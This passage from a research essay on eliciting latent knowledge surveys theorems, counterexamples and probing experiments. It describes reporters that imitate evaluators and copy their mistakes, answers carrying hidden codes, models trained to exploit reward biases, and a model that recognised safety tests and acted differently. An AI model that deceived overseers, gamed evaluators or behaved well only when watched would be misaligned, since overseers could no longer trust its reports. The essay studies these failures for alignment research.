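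Gao's one optimistic case is that, with strong enough supervision, a reporter might find it easier to use the concept of a real tree than to imitate people's judgements. How likely this is probably depends on what the predictor was trained to predict. A model trained only on footage of the vault needs to track the diamond, but modelling the thoughts of an owner who never appears on camera would do little to improve its predictions, so a human simulator would have to supply its own model of her. Modelling people's beliefs helps a language model far more, because nearly every sentence in its training data depends on what the writer thought was true. This is a problem for the argument from natural abstractions, because language models are also the systems in which we would most expect to find ordinary human concepts.

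### A proof about feedback on answers

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about the selection problem. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for an agent's decisions and for utilities that score the result. The other nodes are chance variables, which describe the world. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent sees that variable before deciding.

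In their main example, an AI system reads a weather report that gives the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers a question. The amount of sunshine, *Y*, affects these measurements, but nobody measures it directly. The developers therefore cannot score an answer about sunshine by comparing it with *Y*, and the diagram has no arrow from *Y* to the utility *U*.

An intervention, written σ, changes the probabilities of some variables. For example, the wind gauge might jam, or the reports might start to come from a hotter country. *S* is the set of interventions available for training. An agent is robustly capable on *S* if its policy gets the highest possible training score under every σ in *S*.

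The agent's answer, *D* = *y*, is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if *y* is the value the agent itself considers most likely, so that for every other possible value *z*:

Pᴬ(*Y* = *y* | what the agent sees) ≥ Pᴬ(*Y* = *z* | what the agent sees)

Pᴬ is probability according to the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong. For example, a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time will occasionally make an honest call that is false. Another referee might ignore a correct report because he wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, and his mistaken call would also be honest.

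Friedl and colleagues prove that if what an agent sees always determines the true answer, then above some level of capability its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers would then reward honesty, as long as whoever gives the rewards knows the truth.

In practice, an evaluator, *E*, assigns the rewards and may not know the correct answer. The agent scores 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator is an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would give, a more general version of ARC's human simulator.

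Theorem 5.1 concerns an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes. This means that for some question in training, the answer she is most likely to give is different from the answer that is most likely to be true:

argmax P(*E* = *y* | what the agent sees) ≠ argmax P(*Y* = *y* | what the agent sees)

Here argmax means the value of *y* with the highest probability. The theorem states that every robustly capable agent is then dishonest, because the answer that scores best on that question is the evaluator's mistaken one. Random slips do not have this effect, since a labeller who presses the wrong key on 2% of videos is still most likely to give the true answer. But if an arrangement of mirrors always fools her, a capable agent will learn to give the wrong answer whenever it detects those mirrors.

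Theorem 5.2 allows for a better evaluator, who is right under every σ in *S* but would make mistakes under some σ outside it. It also assumes that the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that as far as the developers know, the method might produce any of them. It follows that the method may produce the evaluation simulator.

The proof compares two goals. One gives *U* = 1 for the answer most likely to be true, and the other gives *Ũ* = 1 whenever *D* = *E*. The evaluator is right throughout training, so the same answers maximise both goals there. An agent that pursues *Ũ* everywhere is therefore fully capable on *S*, and a method that might produce any capable agent might produce this one. If the evaluator makes a mistake under some σ, this agent will repeat it.

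Suppose an engineer labels short programs as correct or incorrect without making a mistake. An agent trained on her labels might learn to predict either whether a program is correct or how she would label it. Nobody could tell which it had learned until it judged a program with a fault too subtle for her to notice.

To keep the problem manageable, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model contains exactly the same variables as the real environment and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. The agent therefore already has the concept, and it and the developers use the same word for it. This assumption is at least as strong as the natural abstraction hypothesis, and probably stronger, since Wentworth and Lorell leave open which words refer to which latents. The impossibility result holds even under this assumption, so ontology mismatch cannot be the only source of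 difficulty.

Economists and statisticians have ways of getting people to reveal what they believe, but Friedl and colleagues explain that these methods solve a different problem. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects to earn the most by stating her actual probabilities, but nobody can calculate her payment without knowing what happened. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you, but the auctioneer has to hand over the object. The vault's owner may never find out what happened to the diamond. She also needs honest answers after training ends, when the reporter no longer receives any reward.

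### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 5.2 depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. If a method might produce any agent that does well in training, it follows almost immediately that it might produce a bad one. The theorem does not give a probability for this. Astral Codex Ten suggests that whether an AI system trained on perfect labels learned truth or imitation would depend on inscrutable reasons, or on something like a coin flip. But gradient descent reaches some of the networks that fit the data much more easily than others. If shared concepts made direct translators easy to reach, developers could get an honest reporter even though the labels did not require one.

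Developers might have a method that favours honest agents without knowing it. Friedl and colleagues would still count that method as indifferent, because they define indifference in terms of what developers know. To get a guarantee, developers would need evidence that their method favours honest agents.

Theorem 5.1 relies on an earlier result about agents whose answers affect only their own score, though the theorem itself does not assume indifference. In the vault, a reporter's answers eventually affect which plans the owner approves, though they don't have to during training.

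Both theorems concern training that scores only what an agent does. If the score could also depend on the agent's internal values, developers might be able to reward it for reporting what its own model implies. Friedl and colleagues suggest further research on feedback from interpretability methods, which analyse how a network works internally. Natural abstractions would help, because an answer is easier to compare with a belief that has a form people recognise. But developers would still have to make sure that the variable they had found represented the diamond and not what people would believe about it.

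### Whether simplicity breaks the tie

A natural reply is that a shared concept makes the direct translator simpler, so even a slight preference for simple reporters would break the tie in its favour.

This reply works if the labels are perfect. Suppose instead that 100 of 10,000 labels repeat mistakes that people reliably make. One standard way to balance simplicity against accuracy is to add the number of bits needed to describe a reporter to the number needed to record the labels, given the reporter's predictions. If the reporter gave a label probability *p*, recording that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. If each reporter is 99% confident in its answers, a label that agrees with it takes 0.0145 bits and a label that disagrees takes 6.64.

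The translator gives the true answer in the 100 mistaken cases, while the simulator gives the mistaken one. The translator therefore pays about 6.63 extra bits on each:

100 × log₂(0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 663 bits

So the simulator is preferred unless describing it takes at least 663 more bits than describing the translator. Changing the translator's confidence would not narrow this gap, because 99% is exactly how often the labels agree with it. Raising the simulator's confidence would widen the gap towards 808 bits, because no label contradicts it.

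Gradient descent does not minimise this sum, so the figures only illustrate the trade-off. They suggest that the translator would have the lower sum here if the simulator had to include its own model of people. 663 bits is about 83 bytes, roughly the length of a short sentence, which is too little to describe how people interpret video.

But the simulator's extra complexity adds a fixed number of bits, while the number of bits the translator needs to account for the mistakes grows with the number of labels. At the same error rate, the translator needs about 66,300 bits for the mistakes in a million labels and about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes, for those in a billion. More labels of the same quality therefore make the simulator more likely to be favored over the translator.

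The simulator may also be much simpler than this comparison assumes, because shared concepts could simplify imitation as well as honesty. If the predictor already has a variable for what people will believe, a reporter can imitate people by finding that variable, which takes about 40 bits. The simulator would then be no more complex than the translator, and a single repeated mistake could determine which one training selects.

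A mixture of the two reporters would be better for the owner than a full human simulator. If all 100 mistakes come from one trick with mirrors, a reporter could translate honestly except when that trick is used. If the exception takes 200 bits to describe, which is less than the 663-bit penalty for the mistakes, the mixed reporter beats the plain translator. It also beats any simulator that is more than 200 bits longer than the translator. It would be wrong about the mirrors but right about a perfect fake. This is compatible with Theorem 5.1, whose proof shows only that a capable agent copies mistakes in circumstances that arise in training. The more varied people's mistakes are, though, the more exceptions the reporter needs, until a general model of human error takes fewer bits to describe.

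### Rewards that a bad reporter can still earn

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a competition in 2022 to find other ways to make training favour honest reporters. ARC received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes, and published counterexamples to all the main types of proposal. It states many of these counterexamples for the case in which a human simulator is much simpler and faster than a direct translator. A shared concept is supposed to rule out this case, so it matters which counterexamples depend on that case. The table covers several counterexamples from the competition and from the original report by Christiano and colleagues.

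| What training rewards | How a bad reporter could still win | Does this require the direct translator to be complicated? |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | The translation takes longer to describe than a model of human judgement | Yes |
| Speed | The translation takes more steps than human inference | Yes |
| Answers that vary with the predictor's state | The reporter uses that state as a random seed to choose among the stories that fit the video | Yes |
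| Working with few other predictors | The reporter simulates a human if it recognises the predictor, and otherwise gives nonsense | Yes |
| Reading variables that the predictor computes early | The predictor may settle what people will believe before it settles what happens | No |
| Answers that change smoothly with the predictor's state | A tiny change in that state may reverse the truth | No |
| Answers that help another AI system | The reporter hides a code in its answers | No |

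Shared concepts would therefore make several simple proposals more promising, as long as the direct translator really is simpler than every human simulator. One such proposal is to favor faster reporters. Christiano and colleagues already considered their counterexample to it less decisive than the earlier ones, because a direct translator can reuse the predictor's inferences, while a human simulator has to make its own. If those inferences produce a single variable for the diamond, the translator saves even more computation.

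The counterexample about early variables works even if the predictor has an ordinary variable for the diamond. In one example, a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and he will steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once the predictor has calculated that the tampering succeeds, this establishes that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. Here it stops early and answers "yes" without using the final value of the predictor's variable for the diamond.

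The proposal about smooth answers starts with a robber who raises a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then tries again in half a second, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator reports a theft in the first nine attempts and a safe diamond in the tenth, although the theft has barely changed. The direct translator reports a theft every time. It therefore seems reasonable to penalise a reporter whose answers change suddenly when the predictor's state changes only slightly.

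But the predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences. Adding "not" to "the diamond is in the vault" changes the list only slightly but reverses the correct answer, so an honest reporter's answer would change suddenly. These sentences use our own concepts, so this counterexample can arise even when the predictor and its owner share an ontology completely.

The last proposal in the table rewards a reporter if its answers help another AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal values. The hope is that true answers carry more useful information than a human's guesses. But a bad reporter could encode the information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions on which people have no settled opinion. Designers can limit this by restricting the wording and checking that the answers are consistent. The reporter might then encode the information by choosing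 which of many possible situations to describe. ARC regards the claim that a reporter could do this as a substantial extra assumption, and gave prizes to proposals that only this stronger counterexample could defeat.

Another entry trains a series of reporters as the predictor grows, rewarding each for differing as little as possible from the one before. A small predictor might be easy to translate honestly, and small updates might preserve that honesty. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that gradually adopts a second way of predicting the world. The honest reporter suddenly needs a second translation, even though the new method has little influence at first. If imitating people takes a smaller change to the reporter than translating the new method, training produces a mixed reporter that translates knowledge held in the old form and simulates a human for the rest. A shared concept would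 help if both methods used it in much the same form, because the second translation would then be short.

Checks for consistency may be the most promising option. A human simulator will describe tampering when it is obvious and deny it in a nearly identical case where it is slightly better hidden. People who compare the two answers may notice that something is wrong. A reporter that reads the diamond's location would usually be consistent without extra work, but a bad reporter would have to give false answers that stay consistent across many cases, without information about which ones the checkers will compare. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some cheating strategy always exists and that a reporter could sometimes find it with little computation, but they call their argument far from watertight.

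### How little information is missing

Burns's list of answers to questions beyond human ability could single out the direct translator in few bits. A shared concept would largely answer Gao's objection about the computation hidden by such a short description, which leaves the difficulty that nobody has the list.

The list of candidates could be very short. If it contains only a variable for the diamond and a variable for what people will believe, one correct answer about a perfect fake is enough to tell them apart. In the example with 10,000 labels, the simulator would lose about 6.6 bits on each such answer, so 100 of them would cancel out the 100 mistakes.

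People can get some of these answers, for example by discovering a fake months later or by having a trusted person operate the vault and record what she did. But such answers rule out only reporters that imitate people who know less. ARC considers training on a series of judges, *H*(1), *H*(2) and so on up to *H*(*N*), each of whom has had more time or done more science than the last, in the hope that the reporter will extrapolate to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to imitate *H*(*M*), a better judge than any used in training, but one who still misses some kinds of tampering.

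This counterexample assumes that imitating *H*(*M*) is simpler and faster than translating directly, which is less plausible if the predictor has our concepts. A predictor may well have a variable for what ordinary people will believe, because it has learned to predict them. It is much less likely to have one for the beliefs of a judge who does not exist. A reporter imitating that judge would have to compute her conclusions itself, whereas a direct translator could read the diamond's location in a single step.

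This may be how Gao's optimistic case could work. The labelers would have to know more than the people the predictor has learned to imitate, and make only mistakes that are rare or hard to predict. A shared concept could then give the direct translator a real advantage, but it would not guarantee success, because other reporters could also fit the labels.

### Fitting an interpretation to the answers

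A reporter that translates the predictor's variables may still translate them wrongly. In mathematical logic, an interpretation assigns each word in a set of sentences to something in a domain, and a model of the sentences is an interpretation that makes them all true. We can think of training a reporter as a search for a model. The sentences are the teacher's answers, such as "the diamond is on the pedestal in video 12", and the domain is the predictor's internal values. Training favours any interpretation that makes the answers true, whether or not "diamond" refers to the predictor's variable for diamonds.

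For example, suppose a lamp switches on whenever there is something on the pedestal. In videos where nobody has swapped the diamond, a reporter could answer questions about the diamond based on whether the lamp is on, and every answer would be correct. More varied labels will expose this mistake, and they also eliminate accidental matches quickly. Suppose a predictor has a trillion yes-or-no variables that have nothing to do with the diamond. If half the answers are "yes", each label rules out about half the remaining variables. After 40 labels, about one would still match by chance, and after 60, the chance of any match would be roughly one in a million.

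This calculation assumes that a word always refers to the same variable. A more flexible reporter could work out what the teacher would say about each video and then construct an interpretation that makes the answer true. Similarly, Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has a model, which is an interpretation that makes them all true. So if an interpretation makes the teacher's answers true, that is very weak evidence that it is the intended one. The flexible reporter would technically be translating, but it would repeat the teacher's mistakes just as a human simulator does.

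When the labels are correct, a shared concept makes the reporter less likely to learn a contrived interpretation, because reading one variable takes less work than constructing a new interpretation for every video. Mistaken labels make this more likely, because they are false under the intended interpretation but can be true under a contrived one. Training would then penalize the reporter for translating correctly where the teacher was mistaken.

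One possible remedy is to train the reporter on interpretability researchers' judgements about what parts of the predictor represent. The researchers could follow the predictor through training and record when each concept first appears, which might let them track the variable for the diamond as the network becomes more complicated. Their mistakes would also end up in the labels, but the labels would at least contain evidence about the predictor itself. For this to work, researchers must be able to distinguish a network's representation of a fact from its representation of what people believe. Some have begun to test whether this is possible using probes, small models that read a network's internal values.

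## What experiments on reading out hidden knowledge have found

In principle, a probe could find knowledge that a model's answers leave out. Experiments since 2022 have tested whether probes and similar tools can do this, which bears on premise 2. They have also tested whether training leads the tools to detect a fact or someone's belief about it, which bears on premise 3.

### Searching for truth without labels

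Collin Burns, who argued that the direct translator must have a short description, also tried to find one. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and on the hope that few other things in a network follow this rule.

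The method turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run a language model on both and record its internal values. They then subtract the average over all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe is a weighted sum converted to a number between 0 and 1. It gives the two statements probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, and training minimises

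[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions with known answers, about subjects such as film reviews, news topics and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because it had already been trained on nearly all of the sets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%.

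Another test is closer to ELK because it made a model give false answers. The researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, which can lead a language model to continue the pattern. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS, which reads the same model's internal values, rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

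CCS does not identify which of its two groups of statements is the true one, because swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ leaves the total loss unchanged. For simplicity, the researchers chose the labeling that gave the higher accuracy, which used one bit of information about the right answers.

### Alice's opinion

The rule about negation fits much more than knowledge. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies it perfectly. For example, a probe can set *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for questions that contain the letter Q, and the reverse for those that do not, which makes both terms zero for every question. The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe might be unable to express them, or training might never find them, so the researchers also ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla,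 a language model with 70 billion parameters.

In the first experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The accuracy of CCS and two other unsupervised methods at judging the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word 100% of the time.

They then replaced the random word with a statement, again chosen at random, that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but did not include her answer to the question. Nearly half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give for texts about companies, but did well on other topics. The other two methods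 mostly kept giving the right answer.

Farquhar and colleagues note that when the prompt states Alice's opinion, the probe may only detect whether that opinion and the end of the prompt use the same word, "positive" or "negative". This cannot explain the result for companies, where the prompt contains no opinion.

Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the network contained the right answer in an easily readable form, as premise 2 requires. The unsupervised methods picked out something else. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces this failure to an assumption in CCS. CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, which is their last word, and assumes that the next most prominent difference is truth.

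Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency rules to fail in a similar way, because a sensible person's beliefs are consistent too. Burns had hoped that a model would contain only a few features resembling truth, so that people could check each one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Correct answers could single out the model's own knowledge only if each of these groups and people would get at least one question wrong.

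### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built models that can answer correctly but are trained to answer wrongly in certain contexts. They fine-tuned each model to give the right answer when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, a model prompted with "Bob" is trained to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 34 + 25 = 59 and accepts 34 + 25 = 69. Fine-tuning eight base models on each of the 12 tasks produced 96 quirky models.

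The hardest test imitates the vault owner's position. The researchers trained a probe only on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts, where people could check the answers. They then applied it to the hardest quarter in Bob's contexts, where the model's output is wrong. They scored the probe by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

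The best probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions. The best probe therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between the other two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%.

This is encouraging for premise 3 because the probe could have fit its training data by learning either the right answer or the answer the model was about to give, which are always the same in Alice's contexts. A probe that had learned the model's answer would have followed Bob's mistakes. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's questions. Developers could apply this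 rule without knowing the answers in Bob's contexts.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. Its main advantage was supposed to be that it could learn from questions nobody can label.

The researchers also tried to detect Bob's contexts without working out the right answers. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual each new pattern of outputs was by comparison. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95. A warning that a pattern is unusual might be enough for the owner of the vault to reject a plan.

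But Bob is a poor substitute for a deceived human, because his mistakes follow simple rules that bear little resemblance to how people reason from misleading evidence. The models also learned the right answers from Alice's labels during fine-tuning, which may have made those answers unusually easy to read. The probes were trained only on correct labels, but a real overseer would sometimes label examples incorrectly.

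### Learning from a supervisor who makes mistakes

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, tests what happens when some labels are wrong. A small language model stood in for the human supervisor. The researchers fine-tuned it on correct labels for a task, then used its predictions, including the mistakes, to fine-tune a much larger model. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels.

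Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the copy trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. If the student trained on the supervisor's labels is right 70% of the time, it has recovered half of the 20-point gap. A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a much weaker model. Results were worse on chess puzzles, where students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors. Results were worst on predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, where students usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

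The researchers then added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term helped much less, and sometimes reduced performance, when the two models were closer in ability.

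Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can outperform its supervisor when the task is already salient to it, meaning that the student has a prominent internal representation of what the supervisor is trying to label. The labels then only have to identify the concept, which they can do even if some are wrong. The paper cites Wentworth's natural abstractions as one reason to expect such concepts. Some of its experiments support this explanation. When the student first learned to predict the text of the ChatGPT replies, without being told which ones people preferred, recovery on the preference task improved by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

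Another experiment measured how easily a linear probe could read the right answers from the student's last layer. Probes trained on correct labels were 72% accurate on the original model. Fine-tuning the model on the weak supervisor's labels, some of which were wrong, made the right answers easier to read, and new probes trained on correct labels reached 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

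The students still copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap in ability between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's labels more closely. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which seems encouraging for highly capable systems.

The trend may not carry over to human supervisors, though. GPT-4 was trained mostly on text written by people, which would have taught it how people go wrong but not how a small model does, so the small model's mistakes were difficult for it to imitate. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human mistakes much more easily than these students imitated their supervisors' mistakes. They also point out that GPT-4 had probably seen people answer similar questions during its original training, which would make the right answers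 easier to bring out. They partly addressed this concern with a vision model that had learned from unlabeled pictures. When trained on labels from AlexNet, a much older network, it became substantially more accurate than AlexNet.

### Telling the model who is judging

Another way to handle a supervisor's mistakes is to describe them to the model. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues attach a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, they tell the model that an ideal evaluator will judge its answer. This resembles ARC's idea of training on a series of better and better judges.

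In one experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit sum and the model said whether it was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting it earned *s* points, where *s* is how easily the evaluator is swayed. In training, the model was given descriptions of evaluators with *s* between 0.5 and 1.5. When then tested with a description of an evaluator for whom *s* is 0, it accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs. Six worked well, but in the other three the model kept agreeing with users.

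Accepting a wrong answer earns more reward only when *s* is above 1, so training had already rewarded the right answer for every evaluator with *s* between 0.5 and 1. The test therefore required less extrapolation than the vault's owner would need. The owner's model would have to extrapolate to a judge who recognizes tricks that fooled every judge in training.

In the other experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. A second AI model rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, against 49.8% without the labels. Before this training, the model had scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. Both experiments measure only how the models behave, not what they represent internally.

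### Asking questions about internal values

Each probe answers only one question, while ARC's reporter was supposed to answer any question in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained something close to such a reporter. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations (its internal values) as input and answers questions about them.

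The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will study. The researchers run the original model on some text, copy its activations from one layer, and add them to the oracle's activations at placeholder positions in a question. They trained the oracle on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about the original model's instructions, made yes-or-no judgements about a text (such as whether a statement was true), or predicted the words before or after the ones the activations came from.

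An oracle could do well on all of this as a kind of human simulator, by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering as any reader would. The tests guard against this by asking about secrets that the text does not reveal. One test used 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. Although the oracle had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internal values. When the secret was an encoded instruction that the model had learned to follow without mentioning it, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

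The oracle found some knowledge that a reader of the text would lack, but it missed the secret word in about four out of five cases. Methods that only prompt the model, such as having it complete a user's message that begins "The secret is", are competitive with the oracle, which matched or beat the best of them on two of the three secret-keeping tasks. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that current oracles hallucinate, give vague answers and offer no way to verify that an answer reflects the activations. It proposes using better training conversations and activations from several layers at once.

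### Descriptions that another model can decode

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which, unlike oracles, can be trained without questions that have known answers. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written description. A second, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the pair together to make the estimate as close as possible to the original. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the researchers applied the method to three of Anthropic's Claude models, including Opus 4.6, and found the descriptions readable and informative.

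The researchers also used the method to investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave. According to the paper's abstract, published by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), AI agents given these descriptions outperformed agents using other tools and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

The training resembles the proposal in ARC's competition to reward answers that help another AI system. A reporter could exploit that reward by hiding a code in its answers. An autoencoder's training likewise requires only that the reconstructor can use a description, not that the description is true. A false description could be as useful as a true one if the two models had come to use it for the same activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its title, between identifying and explaining.

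There is some evidence of this problem. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that the descriptions make false claims about the text the model was reading, and that these do not become less frequent with training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting what the model would do. Part of the trouble is that the reconstructor makes a single best guess, so two descriptions can get the same reward even if they are compatible with different sets of activations. Chen instead rewarded a description according to how probable it made the actual activation, which limited the growth in unsupported details without making the descriptions less useful.

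*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests more directly for hidden knowledge. Its tasks include identifying whether a hint misled a model and detecting when a model has made something up without saying so. Performance improved on every task early in training but later declined on some, so more training to reconstruct activations doesn't reliably produce a better reporter. Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims by extending the method, for example by letting it use activations from several layers and positions.

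### Words a model is ready to use

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, reads activations without training a second model to describe them. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, both at the same point in the text and at every later one. Averaging this effect over a thousand prompts gives a matrix *J* for each layer. Multiplying an activation by *J* and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. The highest scores show what the activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later.

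The words the lens shows often appear in neither the prompt nor the output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the raw sequence of a protein, the lens showed the protein's biological function. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored it, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. The researchers knew what these two models had learned, so they could tell that the words matched it.

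In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the test. When researchers removed these representations from the activations, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had not otherwise shown. This is better evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the model was using the information. ARC's criteria for knowledge include a similar condition.

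The basic lens finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, although the paper describes extensions to phrases. Most of the model's features also lie outside the set of representations that the lens reads. When that set was suppressed, the model could still write fluently and draw many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. So a model might routinely use some knowledge that never appears in the representations the lens reads. The lens also shows what a model is disposed to say, which is a problem for ELK because a model trained on mistaken human judgements may be disposed to repeat them.

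### What tests with known answers leave out

In all these experiments, somebody other than the model knew the right answer. Mallen and colleagues explain that if human experts really could not answer the questions, researchers would have nothing to check the probe against. The researchers therefore withhold the answers from the probe or the supervisor and use them only to score the result.

This is a reasonable way to imitate an overseer's ignorance, but it also means that the hidden knowledge is always something people can express, such as that a sum is wrong, that a review is positive or that the secret word is "moon". Success shows that a tool can find a concept the model shares with us, but gives little evidence about whether the same tool could translate a concept we lack or assemble one of ours from unfamiliar parts.

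The probes that tracked Alice's opinion failed even though only ordinary human concepts were involved, so ontology mismatch could not have caused the failure. This result is consistent with the impossibility theorems.

To test whether foreign concepts can be translated into human ones, researchers need a predictor that lacks the human concept and a world in which they can still look up the truth. ARC's Game of Life example could supply both. A glider and a boat are both patterns of five live cells, but a glider drifts diagonally and a boat stays still. Suppose the labeller sees only the number of live cells in each 20 by 20 block, and has learned that a count of five means a glider. A glider takes four steps to move one cell diagonally, so if it starts near the middle of a block, it stays inside for over 30 steps and looks the same to the labeller as a boat. The experimenters can see every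 cell, so they always know which it is.

They would then compare two predictors. One applies the rules of the game cell by cell, so it has no variable for a glider. Its reporter would have to recognise the 16 patterns of cells that a glider can form as it moves in any of its four directions. The other is a network that has to forecast the block totals hundreds of steps ahead with too few layers to simulate every step, so it would probably learn to track gliders as objects. The experimenters could confirm this with a probe trained on correct labels.

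The experimenters would train both reporters on the labeller's answers in worlds without boats, where those answers are correct, and then test them in worlds with boats. For an upper bound on performance, they could train a third reporter on correct labels that include boats, and for a lower bound they could use one that sees only the block totals. They could also vary the size of the objects and the complexity of the labeller's theory.

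If only the reporter for the second predictor recognised boats, that would be good evidence that shared concepts make honest reporting easier. If both reporters did, ontology mismatch would look less serious than ARC feared, at least for simple objects. If neither did, the shared concept would not have been enough for honest reporting, even in a world this simple.

Individual cells are still a foreign ontology that people fully understand, whereas ARC worries most about a messy mismatch between ontologies. The same test would work for a network with unintelligible variables, because the experimenters would score its reporter against the grid without having to interpret the network.

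## Whether shared concepts settle how the difficulty changes with capability

The experiments so far involve knowledge that people can check. Premise 4 is that shared concepts will still lead to honest reporters when the predictor is highly capable and its overseers cannot check the answers that matter. Two questions bear on this premise: how closely a system's concepts match ours at a given level of capability, and how the difficulty of honest translation changes as capability rises. Readers can easily mistake an encouraging answer to one for an answer to the other.

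### A match at one level and a trend across levels

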